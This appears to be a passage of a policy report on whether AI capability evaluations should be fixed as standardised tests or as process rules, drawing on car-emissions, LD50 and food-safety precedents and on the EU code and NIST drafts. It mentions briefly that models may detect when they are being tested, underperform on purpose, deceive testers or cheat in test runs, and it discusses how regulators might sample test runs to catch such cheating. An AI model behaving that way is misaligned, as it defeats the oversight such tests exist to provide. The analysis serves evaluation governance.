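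So practice can lock in with or without a standard. This partly answers the ossification argument, which tends to assume that an unregulated field stays flexible. But the race described here begins when a government demands evaluations without setting requirements for their quality. It shows that a duty to test needs some minimum standard, not that a government should impose the duty early. The paper's evidence that the race had already begun is also thin. It relies on press reports about Facebook and Google suppressing unwelcome findings, which concern how companies treat their own staff and research, not competition among outside evaluators.

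Apollo Research told NIST something similar in early 2024. It wrote that without independent guidance at that time, the bar for evaluations "could be set too low". It recommended starting with voluntary international standards and reviewing them perhaps once a year. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from a rule that required good ones. One of its staff had also co-written the consortium paper, so the two sources are not independent.

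This came within weeks of Apollo's essay saying that the field was far from ready for law. The two positions are compatible because what Apollo wanted to agree on first doesn't require a reliable test. Its list covered the purpose of an evaluation, who is responsible for what, how much access testers get to the model, how they keep it secure and how they report results. Apollo pointed to medical research, where the EQUATOR network publishes guidelines on reporting studies and can adjust them as methods change. It also wanted accreditation for evaluators, as the European Union has for the bodies that approve medical devices.

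Apollo offered one reason the science might need early rules. It wanted a government agency to collect reports of harm and near misses from AI systems, much as the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines after approval. Researchers could then check whether models that had passed an evaluation later caused trouble. Laboratory work alone cannot supply this information, and companies have little incentive to volunteer it. If a field can mature only by comparing its predictions with events, a government that waits for maturity before requiring any reports may wait a very long time.

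Three researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing in their own names, came closer to asking for fixed thresholds. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) told NIST that the science was in its early stages and that the link between a test result and real-world risk was "still not clear". But they recommended that developers decide in advance which results would stop a release, and also estimate the risk directly. For example, a developer could promise to deploy a model only if it raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%.

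The three authors make no explicit argument about timing, but their advice assumes that an imperfect rule is better than none. That seems right for a developer's own rule, because a company that chooses its stopping point before seeing the results is less able to talk itself into a release. The 0.1% example requires far more from the science. Even the 2025 laboratory trial could not measure precisely how much models helped novices, and the step from laboratory success to an actual attack would add much more uncertainty. The authors conceded that methods for making such estimates were still under development.

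### What does it cost to start late?

An international standard takes about three years to develop, and waiting for the science would have delayed the start of that work. A committee that began in mid-2023 might have published in mid-2026, while one that began two years later would publish in mid-2028. The later standard would rest on better research, but models released in the two years between would have reached the public without a standard in place.

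Drafting standards might also improve the science by bringing in money and people. Anderljung and colleagues thought policymakers could help by "channeling investment and talent" into standards, and suggested that governments pay for research, offer academics computing resources and require assurance in their own purchases. Anthropic similarly said that a future requirement for highly capable models to be explainable to some degree could lead laboratories to invest more in interpretability research.

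Most of this money does not depend on a standard, since a government can fund evaluation research without drafting one. Funding that research was the first step in Anthropic's sequence. A planned standard adds demand, because researchers know that someone will use a good method and companies know that they will have to pay for one. But researchers then work on the methods the draft names. If the draft had named multiple-choice biology tests in 2023, much of the new talent would probably have gone into writing more questions for them, leaving the harder work on laboratory trials understaffed.

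### Where NIST put testing

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5, 2024) sorted AI topics by readiness into three tiers. NIST based the tiers on how much the world needed a standard, how urgent it was, how much international involvement would affect it, and how mature the technical foundations were. Two months later, SIIA requested a similar sorting for individual recommendations.

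| Tier | Topics related to evaluation |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardization | Terminology; methods and metrics for testing, evaluation, verification and validation; incident response plans |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Datasets for testing and evaluation; assessing whether a product conforms to other standards |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Techniques for interpretability and explainability |

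NIST's ranking only partly contradicts those who had called the science immature. It put testing methods in the top tier. The second tier, for areas that needed more work, included the datasets, which contain the questions a model must answer, and conformity assessment, which is how to check whether a product meets a standard. By this ranking, a committee in mid-2024 could begin to standardise how people test AI but did not yet have the materials for a fixed exam with official certificates.

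Even the top-tier placing is weak evidence that tests for dangerous capabilities were ready for standards. The plan covers all kinds of AI, and its examples of testing are bias tests and methods that apply across fields. NIST added that some subtopics in this tier needed more study before they were ready. Urgency also counted towards the ranking, so a topic could rank higher partly because people badly wanted a standard for it.

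NIST warned that a standard that tried to get ahead of the science might prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported giving priority to topics with a body of science behind them. The ranking seems to have been fairly stable, since the version published the following April in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) had only minor editorial changes.

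NIST also tried to speed up the drafting of standards. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts that private standards organisations can take up as proposals. It chose AI testing as one of the first two topics, and started with an outline for public comment. So nearly two years after the proposals of 2023, NIST, which Anthropic had wanted to set the standards, was still deciding what a general standard on AI testing should contain.

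### Two tests that outlived their critics

There are precedents in older industries. European car regulators and chemical safety regulators each built rules on an early test and kept it long after its faults were public.

| | European driving cycle | LD50 animal test |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules fixed | The speeds a car follows in a laboratory emissions test | The dose that kills half of a group of animals |
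| When | 1970, extended in 1991 | 1981, as an international guideline |
| Faults on record | By 2007, in EU law | By 1981, in a published review |
| Replacement or removal | 2017 to 2018 for new cars | 2002 |
| Delay | About 10 years | About 21 years |

Under the European Community's Directive 70/220/EEC, a driver tested a car on rollers by repeating the same slow urban trip four times in 13 minutes, never exceeding 50 km/h. A 1991 directive added a faster section. Acceleration was gentle throughout, and manufacturers knew every second of the test in advance. In Regulation 715/2007, EU lawmakers acknowledged that changes in cars and driving might require a new test cycle and asked the European Commission to keep the matter under review. The replacement became compulsory for new models only in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later.

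The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official test figures by less than 10% in 2001 and by around 40% in the mid-2010s. The test was hard to replace, partly because the EU had defined its carbon dioxide targets in terms of it. When a new test arrived, officials had to convert its results into old-test values, and they judged manufacturers on those values until 2020. An AI rule that set its threshold as a score on a named benchmark would depend on that benchmark in the same way.

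The old cycle still gave every manufacturer the same task, so governments could set a limit and tighten it. The limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.08 in 2014. Emissions on the road fell much less, and in 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected test conditions and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. AI testers now face a similar problem with models that detect when they are being evaluated, though a model can do this without anyone having programmed it to.

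The LD50, or median lethal dose, began as a sensible solution to a different problem. In 1927 the British pharmacologist John Trevan needed to compare the strength of drugs such as digitalis, which varied from batch to batch. He chose the dose that kills half the animals because experimenters can estimate it most precisely. In a simplified modern form, suppose that the share of animals killed follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the dose rises, with a known steepness b. If n animals receive a dose that kills a share p of them, the standard error of the estimated log dose is roughly

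1 / (b√(n·p(1 − p)))

The standard error of the estimated dose is smallest for the dose that kills half the animals. For the dose that kills 1%, it is about five times as large, so an experimenter would need about 25 times as many animals for the same precision. But someone protecting the public from a chemical cares much more about the dose that harms one person in a hundred than the dose that kills half. METR's 50% time horizon is likewise the easiest point on its curve to measure, but a regulator worried about misuse may care about tasks at which a model succeeds only occasionally.

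In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made the LD50 test an international guideline for testing chemicals. That year, the toxicologists Gerhard Zbinden and M. Flury-Roversi argued in a review that its results varied with the animals' breed, age and living conditions and were of little use to doctors treating a poisoned person. In 1992 the OECD adopted an alternative that did not use death as its endpoint, and by 1998 it had adopted two more that used fewer animals. It deleted the LD50 guideline only at the end of 2002. Regulators had defined their categories of toxic chemicals by LD50 values, so they needed each alternative to give results that fitted those categories.

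Here too, the early standard had benefits. OECD members agreed in 1981 to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the work followed the common guidelines. Companies no longer had to repeat the same study for each country, which saved money and spared many animals.

In both precedents, a faulty test survived because targets, categories or trade agreements depended on it. These cases support the ossification argument better than anything its proponents offered in 2023. They also suggest that not defining the legal limit in the units of a single test would be a remedy.

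The comparison with AI is imperfect, and most of the differences weaken the case for an early test. The OECD guideline did not change how rats respond to poison, and cars changed over decades, whereas language models can outgrow a test within months. The two older tests were also useful because they were consistent. A driving cycle may misrepresent traffic, but two laboratories can run it in nearly the same way, so a regulator can at least compare cars. The dangerous capability tests of 2023 depended so much on the tester's skill that codifying one would have risked lock-in without providing much of this comparability.

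AI differs from cars and poisons in one way that favours early action. Drivers and doctors could see the harm that bad cars and poisons did, and could eventually check the tests against air quality and hospital records. There is no such record for the worst harms from AI, and nobody should want to wait for one. The closest substitutes are near misses and test results, which researchers can study across companies only if someone requires their disclosure.

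## Can a standard fix the process and leave the tests open?

A standard that fixes only the evaluation process, without naming tests, cannot lock in a particular test. Governments had used such process-only rules for food, chemicals and pollution since the 1990s, and some theory existed about when they work.

### Regulating the planning

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and point out that a government can intervene at any stage. A technology-based rule specifies which equipment or methods companies must use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and lets companies decide how to reach it. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring each company to identify its own hazards, choose precautions, monitor them, keep records and correct what goes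 wrong.

In these terms, a process standard is a management-based rule. A requirement to give every model the same 200 biology questions prescribes a method, and a 60% limit on the score prescribes a result.

Meat inspection shows why a government might choose to fix the process and leave the tests open. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a plant charts each step the food goes through after arrival and lists the hazards at each one. It then identifies where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit at each of those points, and decides how often to check the limit and what to do if it isn't met.

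The plant chooses the limits, and the department does not approve the plan in advance. But inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and act against a plant that ships contaminated food.

Other rules of this type vary in strength. After a 1984 chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators required companies that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. A Massachusetts law requires companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but they don't have to follow the plan, and the public can't see it.

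Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based rules is strongest under two conditions. First, companies must differ widely, or their technology must change quickly, so that no single method suits them all. Second, the harm must be hard for the government to measure, because otherwise the government could require a particular result. The government still has to understand its goal in general terms and be able to make companies plan seriously and carry out their plans. Without that ability, companies will probably avoid expensive precautions.

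### Did AI evaluation meet these conditions in 2023?

Coglianese thought a standard could fix the process and leave the tests open. In an essay from autumn 2023, which The Regulatory Review republished, he wrote that this approach suits highly varied industries whose performance is hard to define or monitor, and that "these conditions apply to AI". In 2025 Coglianese and Crum made the argument at length in *Leashes, not guardrails*. But they were writing about all of AI, from film recommendations to self-driving cars, and much of the variety they describe comes from that range. Only a handful of companies built frontier models in 2023, and their models were broadly similar.

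Frontier model developers probably differed less from one another than meat plants do. But their technology changed quickly enough to meet the first condition, because Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as well as differences between companies. The models also needed different handling in tests, as Claude's trouble with HELM's shared prompts had shown.

The harm was hard to measure, perhaps too hard for the theory to apply. An inspector can't check every piece of meat for bacteria, but a laboratory can test a sample to find out whether a plant's plan is working. In 2023 nobody could reliably find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Coglianese and Lazer also assume that companies generally know better than the government how to prevent the harm. AI developers knew more about their models than officials did, but often not enough to judge whether their own precautions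 worked.

Governments understood their goal only in part. They did not want models to help people make biological weapons, but they had not decided how much help was too much.

The ability to make companies plan seriously was the weakest point. It requires people who can tell a good testing plan from a poor one, and most of them worked for the developers or for a few small organisations. The UK's AI Safety Institute began work only in November 2023. So the theory favoured a process standard mainly because fast change and poor measurement would have damaged a fixed test more, and it gave much less reason to expect the process standard to work well.

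### How specific should the rule be?

"Process" can mean anything from a sentence about safety to a hundred pages of procedure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose how detailed it should be. Schuett and Anderljung also co-wrote the 2023 white paper, so the 2024 paper develops the same position and is not independent support for it.

Their scale runs from principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to rules that prescribe particular behaviour, such as following a named test protocol. Policymakers choose a point on the scale for each requirement, and can choose different points for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards.

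How specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely their incentives match the public interest. Who should fill in the details depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating and how easily each body can update it, whose incentives fit the goal, and whether higher authorities can oversee the body that writes the details.

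The team applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed before its AI summit in 2023. Four of the results bear on evaluation:

| Requirement | Recommended wording | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Abstract | No best practices existed, and the best elicitation methods differ between models |
| Policies that tie safeguards to capabilities | Abstract | Experts disagreed widely about which safeguards were adequate |
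| Security | Moderately specific | Security experts had useful knowledge, but attacks on AI systems were still uncertain |
| Reporting to governments and others | Quite specific | It was fairly clear what to ask for, and companies had reasons to withhold it |

Schuett and colleagues describe three possible versions of an evaluation requirement. The most abstract would require companies to use "adequate methods" to test their systems. A slightly more detailed version would mention evaluations and red teaming, specify which types of capability to test for, involve independent third parties, and require that the results inform deployment decisions. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing regime. They advise against detail for now, even in voluntary standards, because developers have the technical staff and know which techniques work on their own models.

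Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool". The question about incentives, for instance, doesn't have a clear answer. Developers' interests differ from the public's, and companies could interpret a principle to suit themselves, which might be a reason to favour detailed rules. But companies can also satisfy the letter of a detailed rule while ignoring its purpose. Schuett and colleagues therefore combine abstract principles with close oversight, including powers to demand information and perhaps officials based permanently in developers' offices.

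They expect the requirements to become more specific as the science improves. US nuclear regulation moved the other way, shifting from specific requirements towards principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements did not prevent major accidents. However, nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the nuclear industry, while AI regulators started with less than the AI industry.

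One standard can combine the results for evaluation and reporting by describing the tests in general terms and specifying exactly what testers must record. A committee can require testers to write down how they tried to elicit a capability even if it does not know the best way to do so. This seems to be the strongest version of the procedural view, since it requires detail only where people knew enough to supply it.

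### A clause that a committee could have written

By the end of 2023, testers had run into enough practical problems for a committee to draft something like the following. The wording and figures are invented.

1. The developer shall test every frontier model before giving access to anyone outside the company other than testers. The tests shall cover at least biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and autonomous replication.
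2. The developer's staff and at least one outside team shall run tests. The outside team shall choose its own tests, and its fee shall not depend on what it finds.
3. The outside team shall have at least 20 working days with the version that the developer plans to release. It shall also have a version without safety training, and it may train both versions further.
4. For each capability, testers shall record their prompts, tools, software and further training, the number of attempts and the hours spent. They shall also list any promising method that they knew of but did not try.
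5. The developer shall repeat the tests whenever further training or new tools significantly improve the model, and shall review the results every three months while the model is in use.
6. Before testing begins, the developer shall write down which findings would stop the release. A named executive shall decide in writing whether to release the model. The regulator shall receive that decision and both teams' full reports before the release.

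The clause doesn't specify any tests, but it would have changed what companies did. ARC's evaluation of GPT-4 would have failed the third part, because ARC had only early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI would have had to give ARC the final version and wait for the results. METR's work in December 2023 would have nearly met the fourth part, because METR published task specifications and transcripts, but not its agents' code.

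Some developers would have found it hard to comply. Anthropic had found that supporting one outside audit took staff away from its own evaluations, and there were very few outside teams to hire. A committee might reasonably have delayed the second and third parts until there were more outside teams.

### What could an auditor check?

A year later, an auditor could verify much of this from documents and computer logs, but could not answer several important questions.

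| Part of the clause | An auditor could check | An auditor could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and hazards | The dates of the tests and the release | Whether the list omits a serious hazard |
| Testers | Contracts and payments | Whether the outside team was lenient in the hope of more work |
| Access | Which versions the team used, and for how long | Whether a better-equipped attacker would get more from the model |
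| Elicitation record | Whether the record matches the logs | Whether a method that nobody knew of would have worked |
| Repeat tests | Whether new tests followed each recorded change | How much an untested change had improved the model |
| Decision | Whether the criteria came before the results, and whether the executive followed them | Whether the criteria were strict enough |

The elicitation record is particularly useful because it lets an auditor reject claims that go beyond the evidence. Suppose a developer recorded 50 independent attempts at a task and no successes. The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate would be about 6%. If the developer had told the regulator that the model would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts, the auditor could reject that claim, because supporting it would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. An auditor could also compare companies. If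 one developer had spent 400 hours on cyber tests and another had spent 15 on a similar model, the auditor could ask the second why it had done so much less.

But an auditor could establish only how hard the testers had tried, not whether they had tried hard enough. A food scientist can check a meat plant's limit for cooking temperature against what is known about killing bacteria. In 2023 there was no comparable body of knowledge about how much elicitation is needed to reveal a model's abilities.

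### Would companies just fill in the forms?

Coglianese and Crum accept that companies under a management-based rule may "go through the motions", and conclude that regulators or other outsiders must audit them. Under the Massachusetts law, a plan can commit a company to very little. A developer could likewise record hundreds of hours of testing by people it had told, more or less openly, not to find anything.

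There is evidence that this type of rule can still reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Bennear, which found that toxic air pollution was lower in states with laws requiring companies to plan for pollution prevention. They also cite Minor and Parrett's 2017 work on HACCP rules for juice as evidence that foodborne illness fell after such requirements took effect. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a planning rule could help by making a company look for cheap ways to reduce a risk, which it might otherwise never do because the search itself costs money.

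Coglianese had earlier been more cautious about how much such rules could achieve. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that the results were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" for these strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, noted that research had lagged behind the growing interest in these strategies.

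The pollution and food results are encouraging, but they don't transfer easily to AI. Regulators can measure emissions and count people who fall ill, so they can eventually tell which rules are failing. Industrial accidents are a closer comparison because the worst ones are rare. If a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year, it has about a 90% chance of having none in ten years, so a bad plan will usually look as if it works. A regulator would expect about ten accidents in a decade across 100 such plants, which is enough to learn something, but only 0.4 across four AI developers with the same annual risk.

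A regulator that can't wait for accidents needs another way to check more than the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture takes its own samples of meat, and the closest equivalent for AI is a government team that runs its own tests. This answers the objection well in principle, but few governments could have done it in 2023. A process standard adopted that year would have depended heavily on how quickly governments could hire people.

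### What if developers choose the tests?

A developer that chooses its own tests can choose ones its model will pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) raised this problem after interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It found that evaluations were voluntary and varied in quality, and that outside evaluators had limited access unless they already had a relationship with the company. It concluded that policy proposals at the time allowed companies to "selectively choose what evaluations to conduct" and did not ensure that bad results kept unsafe products off the market.

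Sixteen interviews can't show how often companies abuse this freedom. But choosing which results to publish can be very misleading even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, so a company that could decide afterwards which result to publish would almost always have a reassuring one.

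The sample clause deals with this by requiring both teams' full reports and letting the outside team choose its own tests, but it cannot stop a developer from hiring an undemanding team. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended certifying evaluators, giving them better access, and giving regulators the power to block a release. It also suggested that governments keep some tests confidential so developers could not train their models on the questions.

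A confidential government test leaves the choice of tests only partly open, because an authority has chosen one of them. But the regulator can replace that test without amending the standard, which avoids much of the lock-in. Coglianese and Crum also see no conflict between a management-based rule and a few fixed requirements where the right behaviour is obvious. Their example is requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

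The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked the possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were in 2024. Exploring risks to inform policy came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and mandatory testing or licensing before release last. The ranking is a reason for caution about the sixth part of the sample clause, which comes closest to that last use. Under it, the regulator would see the results in time to investigate, but a good result would not certify that the model was safe.

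### Does "adequate" testing mean anything?

Many process rules depend on terms such as "adequate" or "state of the art". When experts disagree about the best method, a developer can defend almost anything as adequate, and a regulator that objects may lose in court. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that best practices for dangerous capability evaluations did not yet exist, so this is a serious objection to the most abstract version of their own proposal.

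They reply that judging a company's practices is much easier than writing detailed rules for them, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. Anthropic's experience supports the first point, since its staff could see room for improvement in ARC's audit even though no one had written a standard for such audits. But those staff worked for the developer and knew the model, and an outside official reading ARC's report might not have noticed any shortcomings.

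Experts who disagree about the best method can also agree that some methods are very bad. By late 2023, few would have defended a cyber test that gave the model no tools, one prompt wording and one attempt. The word "adequate" could therefore exclude careless work from the start, and the sample clause's list of untried methods would help an auditor identify it. But the word could not settle a dispute between two serious teams that had used different software and reached different results.

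Developers would have to cope with this uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues think the largest companies can, and they would apply the regime only to companies that develop frontier systems. A smaller developer that reached the frontier would find a vague duty harder to plan for than a precise one.

### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (November 2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulation based on evaluations should require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their conclusions. This would make the gaps in a test result visible. Outside experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would help an attacker.

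A claim that a model is safe because it failed a set of tests assumes at least that the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the real, dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out what the model can do. Predictions about the next model need more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list ten, three about existing models and seven about future ones, and judge whether a developer could justify each. Two of the seven largely repeat earlier ones for milder "precursor" abilities, so the table combines them.

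| Assumption | Could a developer justify it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every threat from an existing model | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting on its own |
| Failure at the test tasks, or at tests for precursors, rules out the real ability | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Testers have elicited the model's abilities, including precursors | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have better access than attackers; unclear for a model acting on its own |
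| Testers have considered every threat from the next model | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for a model acting on its own |
| Precursors always appear before the dangerous ability | Not rigorously |
| The gap between them is long enough to act in | No |
| Someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, especially if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record existed |

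The assumptions about misuse are more plausible because testers need to outdo only human attackers, whereas a model acting on its own might find a route to harm that no person had considered.

This proposal would fit into the sample clause as a seventh part, and a committee could have included it in 2023. METR already stated some of its assumptions that year, warning that fine-tuning or better software could change its results. A regulator can also act more easily on a list of assumptions than on a general warning about immature science. For example, an official who reads that a developer assumes its testers are better than any attacker can ask what happens if someone steals the model.

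Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that a developer should have to stop if tests show unacceptable danger or if reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want development to continue only if reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They say several of the assumptions could not meet that bar in 2024. Applied strictly, the rule would have halted any high-risk development that relied on such forecasts for its safety, even if no test had found anything wrong.

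Some people would welcome that result, but justifying it takes an argument about how large the danger is as well as how good the tests are. A standard could require developers to declare their assumptions without also requiring them to halt. Barnett and Thiergart also argue, more modestly, that nobody should use evaluations to argue that a system is safe unless the assumptions have been justified. Under a rule limited to that point, a developer with an unjustified assumption could still release its model, but it would have to base its case on something else, such as strong security, limits on who can use the model or close monitoring.

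### Who decides how much risk is too much?

A process can require a company to set a limit before it tests, but it can't determine where that limit should be. A developer could write that it would cancel a release only if the model designed a complete pandemic virus without help, and still comply with every part of the sample clause.

Food regulation has the same gap in its planning rules, since each plant chooses its own limits. But a plant that ships contaminated food breaks the law however good its plan was, and inspectors can test for contamination. AI had no equivalent in 2023. Schuett and colleagues suggest the principle of reducing risk to "an acceptable level", which leaves open who must find it acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development when a system has "a sufficiently high probability of being dangerous", which likewise leaves open who decides what probability is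 high enough.

Supporters of a process standard can fairly reply that a test standard doesn't solve this either. In 2023 nobody could have said how much risk a score of 60% represented, so a 60% pass mark would not have settled how much risk was acceptable. Under the clause, regulators would at least see each developer's limit before release, and could compare it with other companies' limits and object to a lax one. To block the release, they would need legal power from a government, which would also have to say what level of risk justified using it.

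## Have the rules written since 2023 fixed tests or processes?

Governments and standards bodies have nearly all fixed processes rather than tests. Ten standards, laws, bills and guidance documents written since December 2023 deal with how to evaluate AI models. None of them names a test that every model must take or sets a score that a model must reach.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) came first, in December 2023, with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. NIST has since issued draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1), an outline of a general testing standard, and draft guidance on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2). The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable models on the EU market. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,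 a group of government AI institutes from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, published its joint advice, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. California, New York and Illinois passed laws, and a second Californian bill, SB 813, proposed private certification.

| Text | Force | What it asks for on evaluation | Mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary, with certificates | Define and document how to verify and validate AI systems, and by what criteria | Process |
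| NIST AI 800-1 (drafts, 2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | Test for misuse against profiles of likely threats, and describe each test so that others can reproduce it | Process and reporting |
| NIST testing outline (2025) | Voluntary | Design tests suited to the particular system | Process |
| EU code (2025) | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Run state-of-the-art evaluations, use outside evaluators, set risk tiers and report everything relevant to the regulator | Process and reporting |
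| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, 2026) | Voluntary | Follow set practices in choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Process |
| International network (2026) | Voluntary | Follow set steps in choosing and running automated tests | Process |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Law | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments | Reporting |
| California SB 813 (2025) | Bill | Let private bodies certify developers under rules those bodies write | Process, delegated |
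| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Process |

This is good evidence that rule-makers thought fixed tests were unworkable, but weaker evidence that process rules work. The choices were also not fully independent, because Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 white paper proposing process standards, was later a vice-chair in the drafting of the European chapter.

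ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of a pure process standard that requires little of the tests themselves. An organisation has to decide how it will check its AI systems and write that down, and an outside auditor can then certify that it has a procedure and follows it. The same text applies to a shop with a customer-service chatbot and to the developer of a frontier model, so it could hardly go into detail about viruses or hacking.

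### What the European code asks of a test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can choose to sign the code of practice to show compliance, but signing is not conclusive proof. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe.

Developers that sign must run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and suit the model and the risk. The drafters mention question sets, red teaming, uplift studies and simulations only as examples, but they require every signatory to assess four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

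Many of the other duties resemble those in the invented clause of the previous section. The developer must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and lighter evaluations at trigger points that it defines itself. Elicitation must match what potential misusers could achieve and reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a developer that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of testers, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard.

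The closest thing to a pass mark is a rule that developers set their own risk tiers, which may include numerical thresholds. For each of the four hazards, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its own model has not reached. It adds a safety margin, partly to allow for abilities that testers failed to elicit, and may not release the model if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria.

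The drafters had considered and rejected fixed measures. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. It tightened the reporting duties instead.

Those duties are now the most specific part of the chapter. Before release, the EU's AI Office receives all the relevant results, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. It also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its test runs, the chance that five random samples would include none of those runs is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so officials would probably miss the cheating. With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples under the code, and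 it would be wise to do so routinely.

### Can "state of the art" mean anything definite?

The code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as best at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A developer's duty therefore rises as methods improve, without any amendment to the code. This largely solves the problem of tests becoming outdated, but it also means that neither a developer nor an official can look up what the duty requires today.

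The glossary narrows the range of acceptable answers with three general criteria. An evaluation's results must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity) and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it (external validity), and others must be able to reproduce the evaluation. Signs of internal validity include large enough samples, test questions kept out of the training data, and repeated runs with different prompts.

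These criteria address many of the faults in the tests of 2023. Most of the criteria are ordinary experimental practice, and a committee could have written them down that year without any new discovery about AI. But they would not have included a way to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and this figure became outdated fastest. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. When they published it in July 2025, they warned that the threshold might soon cover more than just the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases.

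### Did NIST's critics want more detail or less?

The draft of AI 800-1 advised developers to describe each evaluation's method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) called "methodological description" too vague to be actionable, because developers could interpret it differently and leave out something essential. The Stanford researchers wanted a list of what to report, including the prompts, the settings used to run the model and any models used as graders. They also wanted developers to release code and data where possible. They cited an index in which only three of 14 major developers had evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

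Responding for the industry, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) argued for less disclosure because publishing a test's operational details could help attackers, and could also spoil the test if the questions leaked into training data. It suggested publishing some of the prompts and withholding the rest. Both sides have reasonable concerns, and a standard could address most of them by specifying exactly what testers must record while limiting who may see it. The European code does roughly this by giving the regulator full results and the public a summary.

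The Forum also found the draft too vague on other matters. It asked NIST to explain what expertise testers needed, and whether developers should measure only the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also complained that the draft did not explain how to run a red-teaming exercise. Business commenters therefore wanted freedom on some matters and instructions on others. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), and took comments until March.

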